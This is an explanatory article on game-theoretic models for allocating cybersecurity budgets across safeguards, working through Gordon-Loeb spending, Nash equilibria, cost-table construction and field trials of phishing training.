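# Attacker-Defender Safeguard Games: Computing Mixed-Strategy Plans and Reading Them as Investment Advice

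## The decision and the game theory it needs

Attacker-defender safeguard games are mathematical models for deciding how an organisation should spend a limited security budget. One player, the defender, chooses protective measures and how far to apply each. The other player, the attacker, chooses what to attack. Computer security researchers developed these models in the 2010s from game theory and the economics of security spending. The calculation produces a set of probabilities, such as "basic training with probability 0.2, yearly training with probability 0.8", which the researchers offer to security managers as advice on what to fund.

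### What the organisation has to decide

A safeguard is a protective measure such as staff training, patching or a password policy. Most safeguards can be applied to different degrees. For example, an organisation can scan its machines for weaknesses once a month or continuously. Each degree is called a level, numbered from 0 (not applied at all) upwards. A package sets one level for every safeguard, and the number of possible packages grows quickly as safeguards are added. *Cybersecurity Games and Investments*, by Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues, considers a firm with about 30 employees and six safeguards with five levels each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible packages.

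Many safeguard plans cost more than an organisation can spend. In a survey by Deloitte and NASCIO, an association of American state technology officials, 86% of chief information security officers were concerned about a lack of funding. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) cite that figure in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* and add that the small and medium-sized firms they worked with generally had a fixed budget and little prospect of more. Besides the direct cost of buying and running them, safeguards have indirect costs in slower systems, lost working time and annoyed staff, and these can undo the protection. For example, employees who must remember a different password for everything tend to pick weak ones. So setting every safeguard to its highest level might be a bad choice even for an organisation that could afford it.

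The problem is harder because the attacker reacts to the defence. An attacker who finds that a hospital's IT staff recognise fraudulent emails can write to the nurses instead. Fielder and colleagues conclude that defenders have to try to "defend everywhere", and that a budget allocation is only as good as the protection it gives the weakest target.

### Spending when the attacks are taken as given

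The best-known model of security spending leaves that reaction out on purpose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm protecting a single set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. Let v, the vulnerability, be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm does nothing more. The expected loss is then vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), which leaves the firm with a net benefit of

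[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

One of their breach functions is S = v / (0.00001z + 1). With v = 1 and L = $400,000, the first $100,000 spent halves the probability of a breach and saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the probability from 1/2 to 1/3, saving about $67,000, which is less than it costs. The best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. For v = 0.5 it is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss (a footnote in the paper prints v = 0.52 here, but the figures only fit 0.5).

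For two broad families of breach functions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%. In one of the families, it can be best to spend nothing on very vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much for what it achieves. The security website Active Cyber (2026) counts more than 2,100 citations of the model, over 160 of them since 2025. The 37% ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function. Later authors extended the result to a wider class of functions, but Kjell Hausken showed that it fails if the returns on spending rise before they fall.

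Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attempt fixed. They present this as a simplification, because a firm can usually do more about its weaknesses than about the number of people trying to exploit them. This seems fair for bulk spam, but much less so for an attacker who looks at possible targets before choosing one. The model also has only one sum of money and one thing to protect, so it gives no way to divide a budget among safeguards that cover different targets.

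Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add a responding attacker to the same set-up. The defender spends first, then the attacker learns how vulnerable the system is and decides how many attempts to make, at a cost for each. In one illustration, the initial vulnerability is 0.75, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs 1, and spending z lowers the vulnerability to 0.75/(z + 1). The Gordon-Loeb rule then gives a spend of about 1.74 and an expected total cost, loss plus spending, of about 4.5. That total assumes a single attempt, but at a spend of 1.74 the attacker profits from trying several times, and the defender's real total is about 8.6. If the defender instead spends 6.88, which Ebel and Mitra call the "price of deterrence", even the first attempt is not worth making and the total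 is 6.88. Across their model as a whole, they find that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon-Loeb rule implies.

A game is not always the better tool, though. Fielder and colleagues report an earlier study by Cavusoglu and others that compared games with a one-sided decision model. The game gave a better expected payoff when the players moved in turn, but only sometimes when they moved simultaneously.

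### One guard, two doors

Ebel and Mitra's defender protects a single system. With several targets, the attacker can respond by attacking a different one, and a toy example shows how this affects a plan.

A building has a front door with goods worth 3 behind it and a side door with goods worth 1. One guard can stand at one door each night, and a burglar tries one door each night. At a guarded door the burglar gets nothing. At an unguarded door the burglar takes what is there. The owner's losses are:

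| | Burglar tries the front door | Burglar tries the side door |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the front door | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at the side door | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the owner treats the burglar the way Gordon and Loeb treat a threat, as a fixed probability, and guesses that each door is equally likely. The expected loss is then 0.5 with the guard at the front door and 1.5 with the guard at the side door, so the owner posts the guard permanently at the front. Eventually the burglar notices and tries the side door every night, and the loss is 1. Posting the guard permanently at the side door would be worse, with a loss of 3, so the best fixed choice loses 1.

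Now suppose the guard picks a door at random each night, choosing the front door with probability p. The burglar may know p but does not know which door is guarded tonight. Trying the front door brings the burglar 3(1 − p) on average, and trying the side door brings p. Raising p lowers the first value and raises the second, and the burglar will choose the door with the larger value. The owner therefore does best when the two are equal, which gives 3(1 − p) = p and p = 3/4. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever door the burglar tries.

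If the burglar really does toss a coin between the doors, the owner loses 0.75 on average with the random guard, compared with 0.5 with the fixed guard. Which guard is better therefore depends on how much the owner trusts the guess about the burglar. Even with the random guard, the owner can still lose 3 on a single night.

### Strategies, equilibrium and the minimax theorem

The example contains nearly all the game theory that safeguard games use. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite list of **pure strategies** for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is one definite move, such as "guard at the front door". In a safeguard game, the defender's pure strategies are the levels j of a safeguard, and the attacker's are the targets i.

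A **mixed strategy** gives each pure strategy a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one move has probability 1. Write p(j) for the probability that the defender plays level j, q(i) for the probability that the attacker chooses target i, and M(j, i) for the defender's cost when those two moves meet. If the players draw independently, the **expected payoff** comes from weighting every entry of the table by the chance that it occurs:

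expected cost = Σⱼ Σᵢ p(j) q(i) M(j, i).

A **best response** is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. If the guard always watches the front door, the burglar's best response is the side door. The guard's best response is then to watch the side door, which makes the front door the burglar's best response. The cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed moves is stable.

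A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. Nash also showed that a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to best responses, which must all do equally well against the other side. The guard therefore watches the front door with probability 3/4, which makes the two doors equally attractive to the burglar. If the burglar tries the front door with probability q, the two posts are equally good for the guard when 1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4. The burglar usually avoids the front door, even though it is the richer one, because the guard is usually there.

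Against a burglar who plays 1/4, the guard loses 0.75 on average at either post, so the guard would do equally well with p = 1/2 as with p = 3/4. The guard keeps to 3/4 because the burglar could exploit a different choice. At p = 1/2, the burglar could raise his average gain to 1.5 by always choosing the front door.

Readers also should not treat an equilibrium as a forecast of what attackers will do. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved an impossibility result for any process of adjustment over time that meets a minimal set of requirements. They conclude that Nash equilibria are an incomplete description of how players may behave in the long run. A defender has a better reason to use the equilibrium if the game is **zero-sum**, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses. The doors example is zero-sum because the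 burglar gains what the owner loses.

For two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, John von Neumann proved the **minimax theorem** in 1928:

minₚ max_q (expected cost) = max_q minₚ (expected cost).

On the left, the defender picks a mixed strategy knowing that the attacker will respond as harmfully as possible. On the right, the attacker commits first and the defender responds. With fixed moves the two sides differ, because the owner can limit the loss to 1, but a burglar whose door the guard knows in advance cannot guarantee any loss. Mixing closes this gap. The guard's 3/4 keeps the expected loss at 0.75 whichever door the burglar tries, and the burglar's 1/4 secures the same 0.75 wherever the guard stands. This shared number is the game value. With two doors, the mix can be found by solving one equation. Larger tables need linear programming, a standard method for optimising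 under linear constraints.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, noted that in two-person zero-sum games the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium, and that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Other games can have equilibria with different payoffs. One of Nash's 1951 examples has an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 2 to the two players and another with payoffs of 2 and 1, so a player would have to guess which one the opponent has in mind. The defender in a zero-sum game doesn't have to guess. Fielder and colleagues (2015) draw the practical conclusion that the defender's equilibrium strategy puts an upper limit on the expected damage, whatever the attacker does. That limit is only as reliable as the numbers in the cost table.

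### From administrators' hours to the Nash Safeguards Plan

Work applying this to safeguards began with system administrators' limited time, which is easy to divide. *Game Theory Meets Information Security Management* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2014) asks how administrators should spread that time over the things they protect. Each target has baseline protection if nobody attends to it and better protection if somebody does. The paper's spam filter, for instance, stops 60% of junk mail by itself and 90% with an administrator looking after it. Two administrators and four targets give six possible assignments, and a mixed strategy over the six gives every target some chance of attention, as in the guard-and-doors example. The paper also proposes a rule for choosing among equilibrium strategies, because several can offer the same guarantee but perform differently against attackers who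 do not play their equilibrium strategy. The guard-and-doors example does not show this complication.

Panaousis and colleagues, also in 2014, replaced hours with levels of a safeguard and added a financial budget. They set up a separate game for each safeguard, counting indirect costs in the payoffs and leaving direct costs to be met from the budget. They solved several versions of each game, each with a different maximum level, to give the organisation a choice of cheaper and more expensive plans. Picking at most one plan per safeguard within the budget is then a knapsack problem, which means choosing the best set of items under a limit on total cost.

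Fielder and colleagues analysed this two-stage method in more detail in a 2015 paper, with a journal version in 2016, and compared it with two alternatives. The first is a single large game in which each defender move is a whole affordable package of safeguards. The second uses no games and applies the knapsack step directly to fixed levels.

Panda, Panaousis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users*, applied the two-stage method to a hospital. Their attacker chooses among groups of staff, such as clinicians or administrators, whereas the attacker in the earlier papers chose among weaknesses at particular places in a network. Indirect costs grow with the size of the group. In the budget step, they add up the expected losses over all the groups, reasoning that a persistent attacker may target every group, whereas the earlier work considered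 only the worst-protected target. They also introduced the names Cyber Safeguard Game, for the game over the levels of one safeguard, and Nash Safeguards Plan, or Nash plan for short, for the probabilities that the defender plays in its equilibrium.

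## Defining the moves and filling in the cost table

Setting up a safeguard game requires a list of the defender's possible moves, a list of the attacker's, and a table of the defender's cost for every pair of moves. The equilibrium calculation takes all three as given, so no later step will correct a bad entry.

### Levels of one safeguard

In the simplest set-up, the defender's moves are the levels of a single safeguard. Panaousis and colleagues used five levels, from 0 to 4, where 4 means applying the safeguard as fully as possible whatever that does to daily work. They also split the network into three depths. Machines that outsiders can reach from the internet sit at the outermost depth, the most sensitive data sit in a private network at the innermost, and a middle layer passes traffic between them. Levels can then differ in how far the stronger version of a safeguard extends, in how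 often staff carry it out, or in both:

| Level | By depth (malware defences) | By frequency (vulnerability scanning) | By both (control of administrator accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | basic everywhere | infrequent | basic, infrequent |
| 2 | advanced in the private network, basic elsewhere | regular | basic, regular |
| 3 | basic on internet-facing machines, advanced elsewhere | frequent | basic, frequent |
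| 4 | advanced everywhere | real-time | advanced, real-time |

Other papers number their levels differently. Fielder and colleagues numbered the recommended actions for each control in the order listed in a published catalogue, the SANS Critical Security Controls. For secure configuration, level 4 is building a secure image of each operating system and level 5 is storing those images safely, so level 5 depends on level 4. Panda and colleagues numbered three kinds of training against deceptive messages, with tests as level 1, videos as level 2 and games as level 3. They assumed that games work less well than videos and take twice as much staff time.

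So a higher number doesn't always mean better protection. This doesn't affect the equilibrium calculation, which treats each level as a separate row of the table, but it matters to people reading the plan, because an even mix of levels 1 and 3 is not the same as level 2. A level is usable if a manager could price it and an auditor could check it, which is possible for "one hour of training a year for all staff" but not for "high".

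### Whole packages

Alternatively, each defender move can be a whole package of safeguards. Fielder and colleagues represent a package as a string of bits, one for each pair of safeguard and level, where 1 means the organisation implements that safeguard at that level. With c safeguards and m levels, there are up to 2^(c×m) strings. Six safeguards with five levels give 30 bits and about 1.07 billion strings.

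Most of these strings are invalid because they apply the same safeguard at several levels at once. Allowing one level per safeguard reduces the count to mᶜ, which is 15,625 in the earlier example. The count still grows exponentially with the number of safeguards, and twenty would give about 95 trillion packages. Fielder and colleagues drop every package that costs more than the budget. They add that the right payoff for a package is not obvious, since safeguards overlap.

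Dependencies between safeguards rule out more packages. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. An invented government finance system must have input validation, and its analyst can add access enforcement, information flow enforcement or least privilege (giving users only the access they need). Including or omitting each of the three optional controls gives eight possible packages. The analyst decides that access enforcement requires least privilege, which rules out two packages. Using all four controls would take 18 units of effort, over the budget of 15, which rules out one more and leaves five.

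The method scales less well than this suggests. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2026) uses a fictional Canadian military system as its example and draws on the government's ITSG-33 catalogue of about 300 controls. The analyst picks 8 mandatory and 39 optional controls, which makes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, possible packages. Of the 17 dependency rules, ten only require a control that is already mandatory, such as an audit policy, so they rule out nothing. The other seven leave about 91 billion packages, a sixth of the total but still far too many to write out in the table.

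Léveillé and Jaskolka therefore built a software tool that avoids listing the packages. The analyst supplies an attacker profile, which is a ranked guess at the attacker's priorities. The tool finds the affordable packages that best protect the attacker's top priority, then breaks ties using the next one. One search took 10.7 seconds, and another, with several uncertain ratings, took 16 minutes and 44 seconds. With 50 optional controls, about 17% of the catalogue, a run takes roughly an hour.

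These times don't indicate how long a full game would take to solve. The tool finds the best single package against one guessed attacker. That attacker does not respond to the package, and the result contains no probabilities. Léveillé and Jaskolka call this a zero-sum game, but the calculation is closer to ordinary optimisation. It has the same weakness as guessing which door the burglar will try in the earlier example. Their rules for pruning packages are useful for a full game too, because it should also exclude packages that break a dependency.

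### What the attacker can choose

Panaousis and colleagues define a target as a weakness at a given depth, such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) on an internet-facing machine. Their twelve weaknesses at three depths give 36 targets. All data with the same weakness at the same depth count as one target with one value. They consider only commodity attacks, which exploit known weaknesses with tools anyone can buy.

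Panda and colleagues define the target as a group of hospital staff, because their safeguards are kinds of training and the attacker's method is deception. Everyone in a group has the same access and the same value to the attacker. Léveillé and Jaskolka use a third definition, in which the attacker picks an asset and a security objective to violate, such as the confidentiality of the database. The military example has seven assets with three objectives each, which gives 21 moves.

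How to define the targets depends mostly on the safeguard. Training protects some people better than others, so its targets should be groups of people. For patching, which protects against some weaknesses better than others, the targets should be weaknesses. The game value caps the expected cost over the listed targets only, so the cap doesn't apply to an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw or telephones a supplier. Merging targets can also make the result too optimistic. If a group contains both careful and careless people and the attacker can tell them apart, the attacker will write to the careless ones, and the group's average efficacy will overstate the protection.

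### One entry of the table

Each entry is the expected loss that remains after the safeguard, plus what the safeguard costs in lost time and inconvenience:

cost(j, i) = w₁ × R(i) × A(i) × [1 − E(j, i)] + w₂ × C(j).

R(i) is the probability of attack on target i, A(i) is the value of what a successful attack would damage, and E(j, i) is the effectiveness of level j on that target. C(j) is the indirect cost of level j. The weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much the organisation cares about each part. If both parts are in the same currency, the weights should normally be 1.

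R(i) has to mean something that the attacker does not decide, such as the chance that an attack aimed at a group gets through to somebody in it. If it meant the chance that the attacker picks target i, the calculation would count that choice twice, once in the table and again in the attacker's probabilities q(i). Panda and colleagues call R(i) the probability that a threat attacks the group, but their reasons for the values fit the first meaning fairly well. They rate IT staff low because they have little contact with the public, and receptionists and secretaries high because they handle a lot of outside email.

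Take an invented firm with 10 people in accounts and 40 in sales. The safeguard is training, with no training as level 0, one hour-long session a year as level 1 and four a year as level 2. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. An attack aimed at accounts gets through with probability 0.4 and puts 100 at stake, so the expected loss without training is 40. For sales it is 0.6 × 50 = 30. Suppose that one session removes 25% of the loss in accounts and 20% in sales, and that four sessions remove 75% and 30%. Staff time costs $50 an hour, so a session for all 50 people costs 2.5 and four sessions cost 10. Against accounts, level 2 then costs 40 × 0.25 + 10 = 20. The other entries work the same way:

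| | Attack on accounts | Attack on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no training) | 40 | 30 |
| Level 1 (one session a year) | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| Level 2 (four sessions a year) | 20 | 31 |

Level 2 is better if the attacker targets accounts, and level 1 is better if the attacker targets sales. Level 0 is worse than level 1 in both columns, so the defender can rule it out.

The cost of staff time is the same in both columns, because the firm trains everybody whichever group the attacker picks. Panda and colleagues instead write the indirect cost as C(j, i) and put each group's training time in that group's column, so the training time of the nurses and doctors counts only when the attacker targets them. In a zero-sum game, that time also counts as a gain for the attacker, who is therefore drawn to whichever group takes longest to train. This looks like a mistake, since their text describes the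 indirect cost as independent of the attacker's strategy. Fielder and colleagues use a cost that depends only on the level. A cost that varies by target makes sense only if it arises when somebody attacks that target.

The table excludes direct costs to avoid counting them twice, since they already count against the budget. A cost is usually direct if somebody has to approve a payment for it. For a training session, the trainer's fee is a direct cost and staff time is an indirect one, even though both ultimately cost money.

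The signs in the printed formulas are unreliable and need checking before the game is solved. Panaousis and colleagues add the remaining loss to the indirect cost, but call this total cost the defender's utility and have the defender maximise it. Fielder and colleagues print the defender's payoff as loss minus indirect cost, which, read literally, means the defender benefits from more damage. Panda and colleagues use the correct minus signs in their game, but print the budget step as a maximisation of the remaining loss. The surrounding text makes the intention clear in each case, but copying the formulas into a solver as printed will produce the wrong plan.

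Writing every entry as a cost, which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises, avoids the sign problem. If the signs are right, raising an efficacy should lower the entry, and raising an indirect cost should increase it.

### Where the numbers come from

Panaousis and colleagues build the first part of each entry from scores. For the threat, they use the 2011 CWE/SANS list of dangerous software errors, which rates each weakness from 1 to 3 on how common it is, how often attackers try it, how easy it is to detect and how well attackers know it. SQL injection scores 2, 3, 3 and 3. They average the first two scores to get the current threat and the last two to get the future threat, which are 2.5 and 3 for SQL injection. An organisation that weights the two equally gets a threat score of 2.75.

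A target's value is a weighted sum of its scores for data loss, reputational damage and business disruption, which are 4, 3 and 2 for the private network. A firm that puts a weight of 0.8 on data loss and 0.1 on each of the others values the private network at 3.7. Before any safeguard, the expected loss from SQL injection there is 3.7 × 2.75, or about 10.2.

Indirect costs are also scores, for slower systems, lower morale and retraining. Real-time vulnerability scanning scores 3 for slower systems, 2 for morale and 0 for retraining. If a firm counts system performance double, the weighted average is an indirect cost of 2. If the scanning removed half the loss, the table entry would be the remaining loss plus the indirect cost, 5.1 + 2 = 7.1.

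The manager chooses the weights, which Panaousis and colleagues call the organisation profile. They see this as an advantage because a small firm can describe its priorities without a detailed security assessment. They got the rest of the data from "a limited set of experts".

It's hard to say what 7.1 measures. On the CWE scale, 1 means that attackers rarely try a weakness and 3 means they often do, but the formula treats "often" as exactly three times "rarely". It also adds a morale score to a product of threat and damage scores, which weighs staff annoyance against breaches at a ratio nobody chose. Doubling all the indirect-cost scores would be just as reasonable and could give a different plan.

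The efficacy values have even weaker support. Fielder and colleagues calculate them from the same four factors, reasoning that attackers get round a safeguard more easily when information about the weakness is easy to find. That may be true, but they don't measure how any safeguard affects losses. They derive both the size of the threat and the strength of the defence from the catalogue of weaknesses.

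Léveillé and Jaskolka criticise other methods for relying on threat likelihoods and success rates that organisations rarely know. Their own method drops the likelihoods but still uses success rates, in the form of effectiveness ratings. The analyst must rate every control for every objective of every asset as none, low, medium, high or very high, which become 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The tool does accept several ratings where the analyst is unsure, and it solves each case separately. In one scenario, changing a single rating for audit records from high to medium replaced one control in the recommended package.

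### Checking one number against field trials

Training is a good input to check because researchers have run large field experiments on it. Panda and colleagues assumed that updating and repeating awareness training removes 30 to 35% of the expected loss if staff complete it once a year, and 70 to 80% if they complete it every month. For tests, videos and games they assumed 20 to 70%, based on earlier research into which kinds of training best predict who falls for deceptive messages. But a kind of training can predict this without making people less likely to be deceived, since those who have sat through security videos may have been more careful to begin with.

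*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The organisation assigned them at random to five groups and sent them a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked on the link saw an error page if they were in the control group and training if they were in one of the other four groups. The training was either generic or tailored to the email, and either a static page or an interactive exercise.

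Trained groups clicked less often than the control group, by 1.7 percentage points on average. Across the ten emails in the trial, the average click rate was about 13.8% for the control group and about 12.0% for the trained groups, a relative reduction of roughly an eighth. After adjusting for differences between the emails, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14%. This corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.1 in the cost table. Panda and colleagues assumed an efficacy seven or eight times as high for monthly training.

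The trial is also relevant to their figure for yearly training. All employees had to take an annual security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. People who had taken it longer ago did very slightly better. This part of the study was not randomised and nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so it can't rule out a benefit that never fades. But it is evidence against the idea that the course gives protection that wears off and needs renewing each year.

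An efficacy of 0.1 may be generous for a safeguard game, for two reasons. First, it is an average, and efficacy varies widely between emails. Training cut clicks on a message about a compromised login account from 3.4% to about 1.1%, an efficacy of about 0.67. For a message about vacation policy, the control group clicked 31.0% of the time and the trained groups 30.8%, an efficacy of about 0.01. The game assumes the attacker picks the most damaging option, which here would be the vacation email.

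The other reason is that a click rate doesn't measure loss. If the attacker needs only one click, the loss depends on the chance that at least one person in a group clicks. With 50 people clicking independently at the trial's average rates, that chance falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. If the damage instead grows with the number of people who click, 0.1 is about right. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what a single account can reach, which is a question for the organisation's IT staff.

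This is partly because people barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later. That may be because people who complete training differ from people who close the page, but Ho and colleagues saw no such benefit from completing static pages, which they take as some evidence that the interactive content itself helped. Even the 19% reduction, the most favourable figure, only reaches the bottom of the range that Panda and colleagues assumed.

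The trial's result is in line with other field experiments. Ho and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, by Lain and others, which followed 14,000 employees over 15 months, people who received training did worse than the control group. The other, by Caputo and others, found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have mostly been more positive, but their volunteers spent minutes on the material, up to 15 in one study.

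Later research gives no reason to raise the number much. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking on the next simulated email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The study was observational and had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the training page from that of clicking. They also found that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. If that is right, a target list based on job titles might miss the difference that matters most to an attacker, which is how likely each person is to click.

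Another field study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), sent more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months and took its baseline in January, before any training. Nobody received the same email template twice, so a change from the baseline reflects both learning and differences between the emails. In the San Diego trial, the click rate ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email.

If four training sessions a year removed only 12% of the loss in each group at the invented firm, Level 2 would cost 45.2 against an attack on accounts and 36.4 against an attack on sales, compared with 40 and 30 for no training. Paying for four hours of everybody's time would then make the firm worse off whatever the attacker did. This only illustrates how a low efficacy changes the table, because the San Diego trial tested short web pages. Hour-long sessions might work better, and web pages that people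 close after ten seconds take almost no time.

### Faults that show up in the table or the plan

Several mistakes leave visible signs, and it is worth looking for them before trusting a plan:

- The plan puts probability 1 on the highest level. This happens whenever efficacy rises with the level on every target and the table has no indirect cost, because the top row is then the cheapest in every column. Fielder and colleagues ran their case study without indirect costs, and every game over a single safeguard came out this way. Indirect costs that are too small have the same effect. In the results of Panaousis and colleagues, the plan for penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system) was always the highest level on offer, so solving a game added nothing for that safeguard.

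- The same column has the largest entry in every row. The attacker then never has a reason to switch targets, and the defender can simply pick the level with the lowest cost in that column. A common cause is giving a level the same efficacy on every target. A game is only useful if some levels protect some targets better than others, and "we assumed 50% everywhere" throws that information away.

- One part of the entry is many times larger than the other. Panda and colleagues measure assets in thousands of dollars but training in units of staff time, and they leave the conversion to money as a possibility. For clinical staff the expected loss without training is 25, while the indirect cost of monthly training is 360. Unless the weights correct for this, the equilibrium depends almost entirely on training time, and the efficacy values hardly matter. Writing the unit next to every input usually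 catches it.

- The plan never recommends leaving a safeguard out. Often this is because the table has no row for level 0. Panda and colleagues include level 0 in their description of the game, but their tables of inputs start at level 1. The missing row is easy to add, since a safeguard that nobody applies has an efficacy of 0 and no indirect cost, so each entry is just R(i) × A(i). Suppose that in the invented firm one session a year removed only 5% of the loss and four sessions only 12%. One session would then cost 40.5 against an attack on accounts and 31 against an attack on sales, and four sessions would cost more still, so the firm's best option would be no training, at 40 and 30. A table without level 0 would still recommend some.

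## What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

The cost table covers only the defender's side. Before solving the game, the analyst must also decide what the attacker gains from each outcome and how much the attacker knows about the defence. Either choice can change the plan, but in several common cases neither does.

### Assuming the worst

Researchers usually assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, which makes the game zero-sum. Fielder and colleagues made this assumption because any other requires a specific picture of the attacker, and they did not want to guess which kind a small firm was facing. A criminal, a political activist and a spy would rank the same targets differently and face different costs.

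The assumption is pessimistic, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it being true. Take the invented firm's choice between one training session a year (level 1) and four (level 2). If the firm plays level 1 with probability p, the costs in its table balance across the two targets when

32.5p + 20(1 − p) = 26.5p + 31(1 − p),

which gives p = 11/17, or about 0.65. The expected cost is then 28.1 whichever group the attacker picks, and for whatever reason.

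### When the thief gains less than the victim loses

Thieves don't gain what their victims lose. A firm that loses customer records pays for lawyers and repairs and loses business, while the thief gets whatever the records sell for. Fielder and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't change the equilibria if the thief's gain is a fixed share of the loss, for example if stolen data sells for a tenth of its value to the firm.

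The proof is short. Suppose the attacker gains αM(j, i) + β, where M(j, i) is the defender's cost, α is a positive number and β is any constant. Against a plan p, target i is worth

Σⱼ p(j) [αM(j, i) + β] = α Σⱼ p(j) M(j, i) + β.

Multiplying the attacker's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how the attacker ranks the targets, so the attacker has the same best responses. The defender's costs haven't changed, so the defender has the same best responses too, and the equilibria are the same.

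However, the share must be the same for every target, which is often doubtful. Someone who sells data gains nothing from the reputational damage that Panaousis and colleagues count in a target's value, while an extortionist may profit mainly from disruption.

Suppose the thief makes a dollar from each dollar the firm loses in accounts, but only 50 cents from each dollar it loses in sales. Leaving out staff time, accounts are worth 30 to the thief at level 1 and 10 at level 2, while sales are worth 12 and 10.5. The two targets are worth the same on average when the firm uses level 1 with probability p = 1/37, so the Nash plan now uses level 2 about 97% of the time, up from 35%.

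In this example, knowing the thief's prices doesn't make the firm any better off in equilibrium if the attacker can't see the plan. The thief's probabilities must leave the firm indifferent between its two levels, so they depend only on the firm's own costs, and the expected cost is still 28.1. The firm has also lost its guarantee, because the 97% plan costs 30.9 if the guess about prices is wrong and the attacker goes for sales.

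### Costs that only the defender bears

A zero-sum table also counts the defender's indirect cost as a gain for the attacker, although no thief profits from an hour that staff spend in training. If the indirect cost depends only on the level, this does no harm. Write S(j, i) for the loss that remains after the safeguard and C(j) for the indirect cost. Against a plan p, the zero-sum table values target i at

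Σⱼ p(j) [S(j, i) + C(j)] = Σⱼ p(j) S(j, i) + Σⱼ p(j) C(j).

The last term doesn't contain i, so it adds the same amount to every target and doesn't change the attacker's ranking. Fielder and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a weaker proof, which assumes that the indirect cost is a rescaled version of the loss and then treats it as a constant.

They also prove that in a game with two levels and two targets, if the equilibrium mixes both levels, the defender's probabilities don't depend on the indirect cost. Suppose the invented firm values an hour of staff time at $100 instead of $50. Level 1 now costs 35 against an attack on accounts and 29 against an attack on sales, and level 2 costs 30 and 41. Solving for p gives 11/17 again. The firm's expected cost rises from 28.1 to 33.2, and the attacker's probability of choosing accounts rises from 0.26 to 0.71. The plan stays the same because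 the defender's probabilities only have to make the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, who doesn't care about staff time. A higher price for staff time will change the plan only when it is high enough to change which levels are worth using.

An indirect cost that differs by target, as in Panda and colleagues' hospital table, does distort the game, because the last term becomes Σⱼ p(j) C(j, i), which depends on i. If the invented firm counted each group's training time only in that group's column, the weight on level 1 would rise from 0.65 to 0.79. Losses that an attack causes, such as the hours spent restoring a system, belong only in the defender's table, so the game needs a separate table for the attacker.

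### Games with two tables

A game with separate payoffs for each player is called general-sum. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025) presents one in which the defender places a honeypot, a decoy meant to catch intruders, at one node of a network. The attacker chooses a node and a method of attack, and each method has a success probability and a cost. Phishing, for example, succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 3. An attacker who picks the node with the honeypot loses the cost of the attack. Otherwise the attacker gains the node's value times the success probability, minus that cost.

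This game is closer to zero-sum than its title suggests. In any cell, the two players' payoffs add up to the total value of the network, minus the cost of the honeypot and the cost of the attack. This sum depends on which node the attacker chose but not on where the honeypot is. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a general test, due to Moulin and Vial, for whether a game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. A game passes if each player's payoff table can be multiplied by a positive number so that, when the two tables are added, every entry is a number for its row plus a number for its column. The test works because no player can influence a term that depends only on the opponent's move.

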